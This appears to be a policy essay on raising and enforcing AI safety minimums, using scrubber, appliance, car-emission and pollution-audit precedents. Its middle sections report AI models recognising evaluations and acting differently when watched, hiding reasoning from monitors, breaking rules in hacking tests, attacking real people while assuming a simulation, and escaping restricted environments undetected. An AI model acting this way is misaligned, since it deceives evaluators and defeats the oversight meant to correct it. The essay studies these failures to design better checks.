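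### Cheaper scrubbers, then better ones

American rules for coal-fired power stations come closer to the comparison in the model, because Congress replaced a required technology with a market in emission permits. Most power stations begun after September 1978 had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their chimney gas. One aim was to protect mining jobs in states with high-sulphur coal, since power stations might otherwise have bought cleaner coal from elsewhere. Congress dropped the requirement in 1990. From 1995 the dirtiest power stations needed a permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted and could sell the permits they didn't use, so removing an extra ton was worth money.

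In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2001; journal version 2003), Popp linked patents to the performance of 180 scrubbers to see what the inventions had improved.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in the share of sulphur dioxide removed, from one year's patents | 0.02 percentage points | 1.58 percentage points |
| Yearly saving in a scrubber's running costs, from one patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |
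| New scrubbers that removed exactly 90% | 44% | 12% |
| New scrubbers that removed at least 95% | 17% | 73% |

Before 1990, inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but hardly any better at removing sulphur dioxide. They began improving removal as well after 1990, even though the number of patents fell. Many power stations could do without a new scrubber because permits sold for about $100 a ton instead of the expected $250 to $350, and because low-sulphur coal had become cheap after Congress deregulated the railways. Anyone who only counted patents would therefore have misjudged which policy did more to clean the air.

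The earlier inventions may also have been able to remove more sulphur dioxide, but nobody installed them until it paid. Popp tested this explanation by assuming that patents took much longer to spread, and the result held. But the samples are small, with 41 scrubbers under the 90% rule and 26 after the change. Nobody had to buy a scrubber after 1990, so the power stations that bought one anyway may have been the ones that most wanted a good one.

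The old rule prescribed a technology, but it set 90% removal only as a minimum, so a power station was free to remove 99%. Nearly half of the new scrubbers removed exactly 90%, as A and B stop at 6. The study is therefore evidence against fixed floors as well as prescribed methods.

A permit market can work for sulphur dioxide because one ton is much like another, but it would make little sense for catastrophic AI risk, because one developer's extra safety doesn't cancel out another's dangerous model. A regulator could reward extra protection in other ways. For example, a developer whose safeguards fail ten times less often than the law allows might face a full retest once a year instead of every three months, or government departments might prefer to buy from it. These rewards should be modest, because each one also gives a developer more reason to make its test results look good.

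### When a good result raises next year's minimum

A firm that expects regulators to raise the floor whenever somebody finds a better safety method may hide its improvements or not look for any. Economists call this the ratchet effect. They described it in Soviet industry, where factory managers who beat the plan could expect a higher target next time, so they learned to produce less than they could.

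Suppose A can find the half-price method by spending 4 units on research. With the floor at 6, the method saves A 3 units a year. If the floor stays at 6 for three years, A saves 9 units and ends up 5 ahead. If the regulator notices and doubles the floor to 12 after one year, A's yearly cost goes back to 6. A has then spent 4 units to save 3 and would have done better not to look for the method. If one of its researchers finds the method by accident, A does best to use it to pass the test with 6 and not reveal that it could now reach 12 for what 6 used to cost.

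Competition can weaken the ratchet effect. If A keeps its new method to itself, meeting a floor of 12 costs A 6 units and B, which still uses the old method, 12. A may then want a higher floor, since B would have to pay more or buy a licence. The ratchet does the most harm when the regulator gives one firm's method to all the others for free, which is also the quickest way to make everybody safer. Popp mentions the ratchet effect as a possibility but does not test it, so the scrubber evidence does not show how strong it is.

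Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law, the regulator would update minimum standards on a fixed cycle and could never lower the level of safety they require. A developer that demonstrated stronger measures could prompt stricter standards for everyone in the next cycle. This would keep the standards from falling behind best practice, but a developer with a promising idea might prefer not to demonstrate it. ARI also wants government examiners to inspect each company's safety practices, which would make such ideas harder to hide.

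A legislature could avoid the problem by announcing the increases in advance. It might allow safeguards to fail once in 1,000 attempts in 2027, once in 2,000 in 2028 and once in 4,000 in 2029, regardless of what anyone invents. A developer's disclosures would then not change its future duties. Inventors would also know when customers will need something better, as the catalyst makers did after 1970. Demonstrating these rates with 95% confidence takes about 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 attempts without a failure, and automated testing can run that many.

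The schedule might prove impossible to meet, so the law would need a way to delay it. After what happened with cars and air bags, the regulator should probably be able to grant one short delay, in public and with an interim limit, and have to ask the legislature for any further delay.

### Taking the minimum from the best product on sale

Japan found another way to raise a minimum. Its earlier efficiency standards for appliances depended heavily on what manufacturers told officials was feasible, and they saved less energy than the government wanted. In 1998 it revised the law to create the Top Runner programme, which started with 11 kinds of product and covered 31 by 2015. The official handbook, *Top Runner Program* (2015), describes how it works:

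1. Officials and the industry measure the energy efficiency of every model on the market.
2. The best one becomes the starting point for the new target.
3. A working group adds the technical progress it expects.
4. Manufacturers get between three and ten years to reach the target.
5. In the target year, each manufacturer's products have to meet it on average, weighted by sales.

If the target for a refrigerator is 200 kilowatt-hours a year, half the refrigerators a company sells can use 220 if the other half use no more than 180. The working group may add very little in step 3. According to IEA's *Japan-Top runner-Room AC,Split AC*, the 2010 target for small air conditioners was only 3–4% better than the best model of 2005.

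In step 2, officials leave out custom-made goods, products that a company sells below cost to improve its image, and techniques whose safety and reliability nobody has established. They also leave out unusual technologies with a small market share and an uncertain future, because a target based on one might drive every ordinary product off the market.

ECCJ (2006), Japan's energy conservation centre, compared the early results with the government's forecasts:

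| Product | Forecast improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerators, 1998–2004 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Video recorders, 1997–2003 | 58.7% | 73.6% |
| Televisions, 1997–2003 | 16.4% | 25.7% |
| Air conditioners, 1997–2004 | 66.1% | 67.8% |
| Petrol cars | 23.0% (1995–2010) | 22.0% (1995–2004) |

Japanese officials expected efficiency to improve by 35% across 13 product groups, and it improved by 48%, according to bigEE, an information platform on energy efficiency. But the forecast may simply have been cautious, and appliances would have improved to some extent anyway. Japan also revised some of its measurement methods to match real use more closely, which suggests that the earlier figures did not fully reflect how appliances performed in people's homes.

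Top Runner weakens the ratchet effect but doesn't remove it. The company with the best product raises everyone's target, including its own, but it is closer to that target than its rivals and has several years to profit from its lead. But manufacturers might agree, perhaps without discussing it, to hold back their best products until officials have finished measuring. This would be easier for a handful of AI developers than for dozens of appliance makers.

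APEC's *Household Appliances in Japan and the Philippines* makes a different criticism of the method, that the best product may be a poor guide to what is technically and economically feasible. That product could be unusual and expensive, or the whole industry could be doing badly. The second possibility is more worrying for AI, because by Stelling and colleagues' criteria even a company that copied every developer's best practice would score only about 52%. A Top Runner rule would bring other developers up to the leader's standard, which may not be safe enough.

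An AI version would also have to drop the averaging and require every model to meet the target, because selling safer models doesn't make up for selling one that helps people build weapons. The regulator would need a separate target for each kind of protection, because the developer with the best misuse filters may not have the best security. A lead time of three to ten years would be far too long.

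With those changes, the approach could work quite well for anything officials can measure. Once everyone in the model can use the half-price method, C's 9 units of protection cost 4.5. The regulator could then raise the floor from 6 to 9, and A and B would still pay less than the 6 they paid before the discovery.

### How often an AI minimum would need revising

METR's November 2026 assessment gives some idea of how quickly a minimum could become outdated, at least at one company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that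 the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Suppose a legislature thought in 2025 that a review every two years would keep a minimum reasonably current. The table shows how soon the same amount of progress arrives at each of these speeds:

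| Speed compared with the earlier period | Time in which two years' progress arrives |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 22 months |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 17 months |
| 1.9 (central estimate) | 13 months |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 8 months |

An annual review therefore looks about right, though it could prove too slow. Japan's procedure would not keep up, because setting a Top Runner standard takes about a year and a half. With progress now 1.9 times as fast, that time would see nearly three years' worth of progress at the old speed.

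METR measured what models can do on well-specified tasks, not how quickly safeguards fail or improve. Some parts of a rule also become outdated faster than others. A named filter or a list of test questions can be useless within months, while a limit of one failure in a thousand attempts will mean the same thing next year, although the legislature may want a stricter limit as more people use the models. This is another reason to put only the required result in the statute and leave the tests and approved methods to a regulator, which should update them at least once a year.

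No state law sets a minimum level of protection that could be raised over time, and current rules mostly provide for updating other things. SB 53 requires each large developer to review its own framework at least once a year. California also reviews the law's definitions every year, but that review can only lead to recommendations. Signatories of the EU Code reassess their frameworks at least every twelve months and generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. The European Commission can also change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law.

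ARI would have the regulator review both the minimum standards and the compute threshold on a fixed cycle, but its blueprint does not specify the length. ARI recognises that automated research could move faster than any fixed cycle. Developers would therefore file confidential figures every quarter on how much of their research is done by AI, and report any material change within four business days. The regulator could use these filings to bring a review forward.

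The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. This would force Congress to review the law, but if Congress failed to agree, a safety floor that was never supposed to be lowered would disappear at once.

A duty to review a standard does not guarantee that anyone will change it. The 1970 Clean Air Act required a review of the standards for new power stations every four years, but Popp found signs that minimum efficiency requirements had not kept up with the technology. It helps to decide in advance what happens if the regulator does nothing. For instance, if the approved package of safeguards expires after twelve months and the regulator has not acted, developers would have to prove that their safeguards work. The minimum should stay in force until the regulator replaces it.

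No review schedule will be enough if progress keeps accelerating. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She is right to call it naive, but a regulator would need some power to act between reviews in case it proves roughly right. ARI proposes emergency orders that could halt a dangerous activity at once and would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

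### Whether a race to the top would be enough

Some people think that competition can provide much of the incentive to find better safety methods without a legal minimum. Anthropic in particular has promoted a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that it can succeed commercially while taking safety seriously, and its rivals feel pressure to match it. The company does not claim that this makes regulation unnecessary, but others could argue that if developers copy the safest company anyway, a legal minimum adds paperwork and may set the wrong standard.

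Competition does improve the kinds of safety that customers notice, and it works faster than any regulator could. If a coding assistant deletes files or falsely reports that it ran a test, users complain within hours and some switch to a rival. The developer then has a strong reason to fix the problem quickly, and once it does, other developers need to fix the same problem in their own products.

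The spread of safety frameworks is the usual evidence that competition also pushes companies to address catastrophic risk. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within nine months, and by December 2025 METR could compare 12. But Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic, just before a deadline that it and other companies had accepted at a government summit in Seoul, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread was due to competition and how much to governments. Publishing a framework also takes little effort. xAI's contained very little, and the company later dropped its numerical limits, so competition has not led every company to strengthen its framework.

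Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe, because most of the benefit goes to other people. The same was true of car buyers and pollution. In *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Johnson describes how Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, argued in 1970 that individuals would not choose to spend more on cleaner cars, so government had to shape the market. The industry's one voluntary effort by then was to fit all new cars sold in California in 1961 with a device that kept some engine gases from escaping. Lee and colleagues report that it did not actively look for other ways to cut emissions after that. The larger cuts came after governments required them.

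A race also helps least with the developer that matters most, A, which is the most likely of the three to cause a disaster. In the model, competition might lead A to double its spending from 2 to 4. That would be an impressive success for voluntary action, but A would still be below the floor of 6.

But a floor can also support the race, because it narrows the spending gap between developers. Without a rule, C spends 7 units a year more than A, and A can use the savings to cut its prices or train a bigger model. With a floor of 6, the gap shrinks to 3, and then to 1.5 after the half-price method arrives. C is then under less pressure to give up its extra protection. The race could also work better if customers, employees and investors could see who was ahead, which depends on developers publishing results that outsiders can compare.

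## Anticipating how developers will game each design

A developer games a rule when it meets the rule's letter or passes its test without delivering the safety that its writers wanted. It can improve its published results without making its models any safer, or comply by changing something that has little to do with safety, such as the length of a training run or the wording of its own policy. Gaming takes four main forms, and the design of a rule affects which is easiest.

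| Kind of gaming | Invented example | Most exposed design |
|---|---|---|
| Performing only on the test | A model refuses the regulator's questions but answers similar ones from customers. | A fixed standard with one set test, or a performance standard that officials measure with one |
| Staying just outside a threshold | A developer ends a training run just below the level at which a law applies. | Any rule whose duties begin or change at a set number |
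| Complying on paper | A company files a risk assessment that nobody reads before deciding on a release. | A management-based rule, or a prescribed form |
| Rewriting one's own standard | A company loosens a limit in its policy a week before a model would break it. | A management-based rule that lets the company choose its own limits |

How easily developers can game a rule often depends more on how officials measure compliance than on whether the rule is a floor or a fixed standard. If officials check compliance with 500 published questions, developers can game a floor as easily as a fixed standard.

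### Performing only on the test

American regulators test new cars in a laboratory, where the car stands on rollers and a driver follows a set sequence of speeds and stops. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected this test by tracking the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

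Engineers at West Virginia University discovered the problem by measuring the same gases on the road. For a study published in 2014, they put portable equipment in three diesel cars and drove them in California, taking one to Seattle and back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed the laboratory test. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that made little difference. It confessed in September 2015, after officials threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

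European carmakers mostly used other means to open a gap between fuel consumption in the official test and on the road. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, measured this gap with a Dutch fuel-card company's records of 66 million filling-station visits by more than 250,000 drivers between January 2004 and May 2015. At each visit, the company recorded the car, the amount of fuel bought and the odometer reading, which the driver typed in. Reynaert and Sallee used these records to calculate each model's actual fuel consumption and compared it with the official rating.

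Until 2007 no European policy depended directly on these ratings, and the gap was small and fairly stable. That year the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of each carmaker's new cars, measured by the same laboratory test. Several countries then tied their car taxes to the results. No carmaker met the limit at the time, and if none had changed its cars, the average fine would have been €1,250 per car.

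The gap then grew quickly, averaging more than 50% for 2014 models. At that gap, a car rated at 4 litres per 100 kilometres would have used more than 6. Reynaert and Sallee calculate that about 65% of the improvement in test results since the policy began was false. The pattern was similar for all carmakers. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could make the gap look too large in every year, but it wouldn't explain why the gap grew.

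The European car test was easy to game. Carmakers paid the laboratories, and the rules did not expressly forbid them from sending in a modified car. According to press and industry accounts, they removed optional equipment and side mirrors, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres. American rules describe the test car in much more detail, which makes such tricks harder. But Volkswagen still cheated on the American test, and the detailed protocol may have helped it, because a test that runs the same way every time is easier to recognise. Anyone who writes a protocol for AI models faces the same trade-off between preventing such tricks and keeping the test hard to recognise.

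Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European car market produced an awkward result for regulators, because buyers gained overall from gamed fuel-economy ratings even when the ratings fooled them. A buyer who believes a false rating may choose the wrong car because she underestimates what the fuel will cost. But gaming also saves the carmaker the cost of real compliance, and some of that saving reaches her through a lower price. The effect on prices was about ten times as large as the harm from bad choices over a wide range of assumptions.

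When there is no regulation, gaming hurts buyers, who pay more for an improvement that doesn't exist, but under a regulation it mostly hurts other people. Reynaert and Sallee value the cuts in carbon emissions that didn't happen at $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014. They also find that a regulation roughly triples what a single company gains by gaming while its rivals stay honest.

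An AI developer's customers could be in much the same position as the car buyers. A model with weaker safeguards may cost less, refuse fewer requests and come out sooner, while strangers bear most of the risk of a catastrophe. Regulators therefore can't rely on customers to complain when a developer games a safety test.

### When a model recognises the test

AI models can behave differently on tests without being programmed to. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. A Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading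 it. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once it told them about a monitor.

The 96% figure is weaker evidence against Mythos 5.2 than it seems, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. If the model suspects a test nearly as often when it works for real customers, it can't easily limit its good behaviour to tests. A regulator would need both figures to know whether the model can tell tests from real use.

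Anthropic has published a measure that is closer to behaviour. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company ran automated audits and examined the model's internal workings during each one. A judge model found signs that awareness of the test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanies a new model, offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Readers therefore don't know in which direction to correct the safety results.

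Knowing that it is being tested does not always improve a model's results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, compared the choices six models made in safety tests and in comparable real use when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six did worse in the tests, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests than on the road. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

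*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that seems at first to contradict this. Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of its attempts at a task that invited cheating, but in only 7% when the prompt opened by saying that the task was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The two studies may be consistent, because peralice's sentence also hinted at the purpose of the test. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

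Developers and the public have a good claim to know what an official test measures, but a model that learns this may behave differently. A regulator can tell the developer what the test measures and leave this out of the model's instructions. Later models may still learn it from their training data, especially if the regulator publishes it.

Models also cheat on tests in the ordinary sense of breaking the rules. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports on hacking tests in which Britain's AISI gave models a goal and told them what was off limits. It ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic 475 times each, and they broke the rules to reach the goal in between 7.8% and 14.1% of runs, depending on the model. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its counts as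 lower bounds because the monitor it used to find cheating may have missed some.

Cheating of this kind makes a model look better at hacking than it is. In a test of dangerous capabilities, this errs on the side of caution, because officials would demand more safeguards than the model needs. The error is more serious if officials use the result to argue that the model follows instructions.

### Deceit and learned behaviour

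Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise a test, but none of these AI findings shows that a developer did anything similar. A model may learn to treat tests differently because its training rewarded it for behaving well in many exercises that resembled tests. Investigators at Volkswagen could look for the people who gave the orders, but a similar search at an AI developer might find that nobody gave any, even though the test results were misleading.

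A developer that deliberately trains a model to pass the regulator's test, without making it safer elsewhere, is deceiving the regulator. So is one that reports a test result without disclosing that it knows the model behaves very differently in real use. A developer that never checks for such a difference falls somewhere between honesty and deception. Officials should therefore decide whether a result is reliable separately from whether anyone deserves a penalty, since only the penalty depends on what the developer knew.

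A model can also excuse harmful behaviour by assuming that it is in a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

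They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could keep its good results and dismiss the bad ones on the grounds that the model knew it was being tested, even though the same doubt applies to both.

Gaming can show up as a difference between behavior in tests and in real use, as it did with Volkswagen. Officials can compare a model's choices in tests with its choices in similar situations in real use, which OpenAI has begun to do for its own models. They can also change a test's wording while keeping the task the same and see whether the result changes. Either comparison can reveal a problem without showing who, if anyone, intended it.

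The comparison is harder for AI than for cars. West Virginia University could use its own equipment on the road, but the records of how a model behaves for its customers mostly belong to the developer. Those records may also become less informative. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's December findings, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected. In one simulation with weak protections, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts to leave its restricted environment succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it succeeded undetected in about 16% of all runs. If a monitor misses more in real use, the gap between tests and use will look smaller or larger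 than it is.

### Staying just outside a threshold

Japan's Top Runner fuel economy targets for cars, which each company has to meet on average, loosen in steps as cars get heavier. Under the older of two sets of targets, a car just below 1,520 kilograms had to travel 13 kilometres per litre, but a car of 1,520 kilograms had to travel only 10.5. Adding 10 kilograms to a 1,510-kilogram car that travelled 11 kilometres per litre could therefore make it help its maker meet the average instead of hurting it.

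Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for this in data on all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They sorted each year's versions, which numbered between about 1,200 and 1,700, into 10-kilogram weight groups. They fitted a smooth curve to the groups away from the steps to estimate how many versions there would otherwise have been at each step. Under the older targets, there were about 390 versions at 1,520 kilograms, where the curve predicted about 100. At 2,020 kilograms, there were more than eight times as many as predicted.

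When new targets moved the steps in 2009, the clusters moved too, which is hard to explain except as gaming. Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers had made about 10% of the versions heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. Because they assume that no car moved up more than one step, the true increase may be larger.

The added weight used more fuel, which defeated some of the purpose of the rule. It also made the cars more dangerous to other people on the road, at a cost that Ito and Sallee roughly estimate at $1 billion a year. But a single target for all cars would have been much harder for heavy cars to meet. In their simulations, the weight-based rule was still more efficient than a single target, unless companies could trade compliance with one another.

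Companies also stay small to avoid rules. Ito and Sallee cite evidence that American livestock farms shrank to stay below the size at which stricter federal rules applied, and more tentative evidence that some firms shrank to avoid securities rules. A study of the Clean Air Act found no such shrinking, though firms did move to counties with looser rules.

Coverage thresholds for AI create a similar temptation. A developer that plans a training run of 1.04 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.9 × 10^25, lose very little capability and stay below the state laws' threshold of 10^26. It could also shift some of the computing into a category that the law doesn't count. There is no public evidence that any developer has done either to avoid a law. Training a model with fewer operations than the threshold isn't suspicious in itself, since developers have strong commercial reasons to train efficiently.

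In Ito and Sallee's model, the harm from such a rule grows with how easily companies can change the characteristic it depends on, so regulators have a reason to choose one that is hard to change. Japanese carmakers added weight to their cars even though this made the cars worse in ways that buyers notice. Moving computing from a counted category to an uncounted one may not make an AI model worse at all.

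The usual sign of gaming is a cluster of products just outside the threshold, especially one that moves when the threshold does. Ito and Sallee had more than 10,000 car versions to look at under the older targets alone, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so officials would have to examine individual cases to detect the same behaviour at an AI developer. They would have reason to ask for an explanation if a training run stopped shortly before the threshold although the original plan went past it, or if the developer suddenly used much more computing of a kind that doesn't count towards the threshold.

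A developer can also stay below a danger threshold by not trying very hard to find out what its model can do. The sign of this is a result just below the limit when the developer has made little effort to get a higher one.

### Complying on paper

Rules that require plans and reports are the most exposed to paper compliance, because a company can write a thorough document without changing its decisions. xAI's current framework, for example, covers more risks than the previous one but has fewer limits that an outsider can check. A prescribed form doesn't solve this. The panels on Grenfell Tower were certified, but their manufacturer had concealed bad test results from the certifier.

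Selective reporting is hard to catch because every published number may be true. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a high score on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, as Meta's announcement indicated. The publicly released version ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site in the months before the launch.

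Picking the best of many results makes a model look better than it is. If 27 versions are equally good but chance moves their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points above the versions' true level on average. LMArena measures popularity rather than safety, but a developer could game a refusal test the same way by running it on many versions and publishing only the best result.

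A company can also use an outside reviewer without giving up control of what the public reads. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to do AI research before the model's release and drafted a summary for the system card. Anthropic could then review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed the arrangement, and nothing suggests that editing changed its conclusions, but readers can't tell what the draft said. If a law required only "an outside evaluation", a less scrupulous company could make the same arrangement with a more obliging evaluator.

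Inspectors can best detect paper compliance by asking a company which release a risk assessment delayed, or which safeguard the company changed because of one. If the company can't name any after several models, the assessments are probably a formality, although a careful company might occasionally have found nothing to change. Another sign is identical paragraphs in reports on very different models.

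The signs of selective reporting are mostly omissions. A report may give a score without the number of versions or attempts behind it, or leave out a test that the previous report included. Sometimes the company has tested a different version from the one it sells. It may have a good reason for any of these, such as dropping a test that has become too easy, but it should be able to give that reason.

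### Rewriting a standard one sets for oneself

A company that writes its own limits can also rewrite them. This is mainly a weakness of management-based rules like SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write but lets them change the contents. A developer can't rewrite a limit that the legislature set, although it can lobby the legislature to change it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks that this has already happened widely. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* states that in the past two years all three of the top companies have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them, and that no external standard prevented this. ARI campaigns for binding federal standards and does not list instances there, but there are public examples from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

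- **OpenAI** revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including a public acknowledgement of the change.
- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report and published a short one about three weeks later. It explained that the first release had been experimental.
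- **Anthropic** narrowed its security requirements for more dangerous models in May 2025, so that they no longer covered theft by some employees with access to sensitive systems. About a week later it announced the first model for which it was applying those requirements. In February 2026 it also dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and argued that pausing alone would do little good if competitors carried on.

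These changes differ in seriousness, and not all are gaming. A company that finds a safeguard useless should be free to remove it, and companies writing policies in 2023 could hardly anticipate the models of 2026. Anthropic's argument about competitors may be right, but if it is, the commitment was only as strong as competition allowed, which is a reason not to rely on such commitments in place of a legal minimum.

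The timing of a policy change helps show whether a company is gaming its policy or has learned something about the risk. A company that loosens a limit shortly before a model would break it has probably chosen the new limit to fit the model. The most direct check is to apply the previous version of the policy to the new model. If the model would have failed the old version and passes the new one, the company should be able to point to something it learned about the risk, such as a test result or an incident. A rival's release date doesn't justify the change, because it isn't evidence of how dangerous the company's own model is.

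Comparing versions of a company's framework doesn't work if the company wrote the exception in advance. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it drop safeguards in response to a rival's release without changing the text. Someone has to check when the company uses the exception and whether the safeguards it drops were related to what the rival did.

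## Checking compliance: auditors, outside tests and penalties

What an inspector has to see depends on how the rule is written. For a duty on biological misuse, the three main designs would need quite different inspections:

| The rule requires | What the inspector must see | What is hardest to settle |
|---|---|---|
| A prescribed filter | Software versions, settings and logs | Whether customers use the same system that the inspector saw |
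| A maximum failure rate | The model itself and details of its safeguards | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| The company's own plan | Internal reports, release decisions and the staff who made them | Whether the plan is any good, as well as whether the company followed it |

An official can check the filter against a list, and a second official would usually reach the same answer. Checking whether a model meets a minimum result takes skilled attackers, access to the model and a judgement about when to stop, so an auditor who wants to please the company can stop early. But auditors can also give false answers when they only have to read a meter, as some did in India.

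### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, many highly polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gas, and reports to the state regulator. The High Court introduced these audits because government inspections seemed to have failed. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

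Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire private auditors. They randomly put about half of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
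2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the cost of a proper audit. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which usually didn't.
3. Engineering colleges returned without warning to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

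Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney gas, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

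The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more violations at the plants under the new one. This suggests that the new system changed how firms reported and did not just attract more honest ones.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

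The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction in pollution, probably because of how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant was over ten times the limit. An honest report therefore carried little risk of severe punishment for a plant slightly over the limit.

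Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise them. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the plants or auditors might have found ways to influence the colleges. A tentative estimate puts the gross cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, under strong assumptions.

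### Europe takes the test onto the road

The European Union changed the test instead of the auditor. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that commissioned the road tests exposing Volkswagen, reported that new diesel cars driven on the road emitted on average about seven times the European limit for nitrogen oxides. From September 2017, new types of car had to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test, and from September 2019 every new car had to meet the road limits. In the road test, a car carries portable measuring equipment for 90 to 120 minutes through towns and along country roads and motorways. Traffic and weather vary, so the car's software can't recognise the test by a fixed sequence of speeds.

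Carmakers got a looser limit in return. The laboratory limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, but on the road a car could at first emit 2.1 times as much, or 168 milligrams. The EU later tightened this to 1.43 times, or about 114 milligrams. Governments defended the margin partly on the grounds that portable equipment is less precise than laboratory equipment, but the original 2.1 multiple was much larger than measurement error required.

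Later measurements found that diesel cars approved under the road test emitted far less than earlier ones, and many were below the laboratory limit. There was no comparison group, and the Volkswagen scandal and a new laboratory test came at about the same time, which makes it hard to isolate the road test's effect. But carmakers fitted better exhaust treatment to cars that had to pass on the road, as one would expect if the test mattered. The road test also has gaps, because its limits apply only within set ranges of temperature, altitude and driving style.

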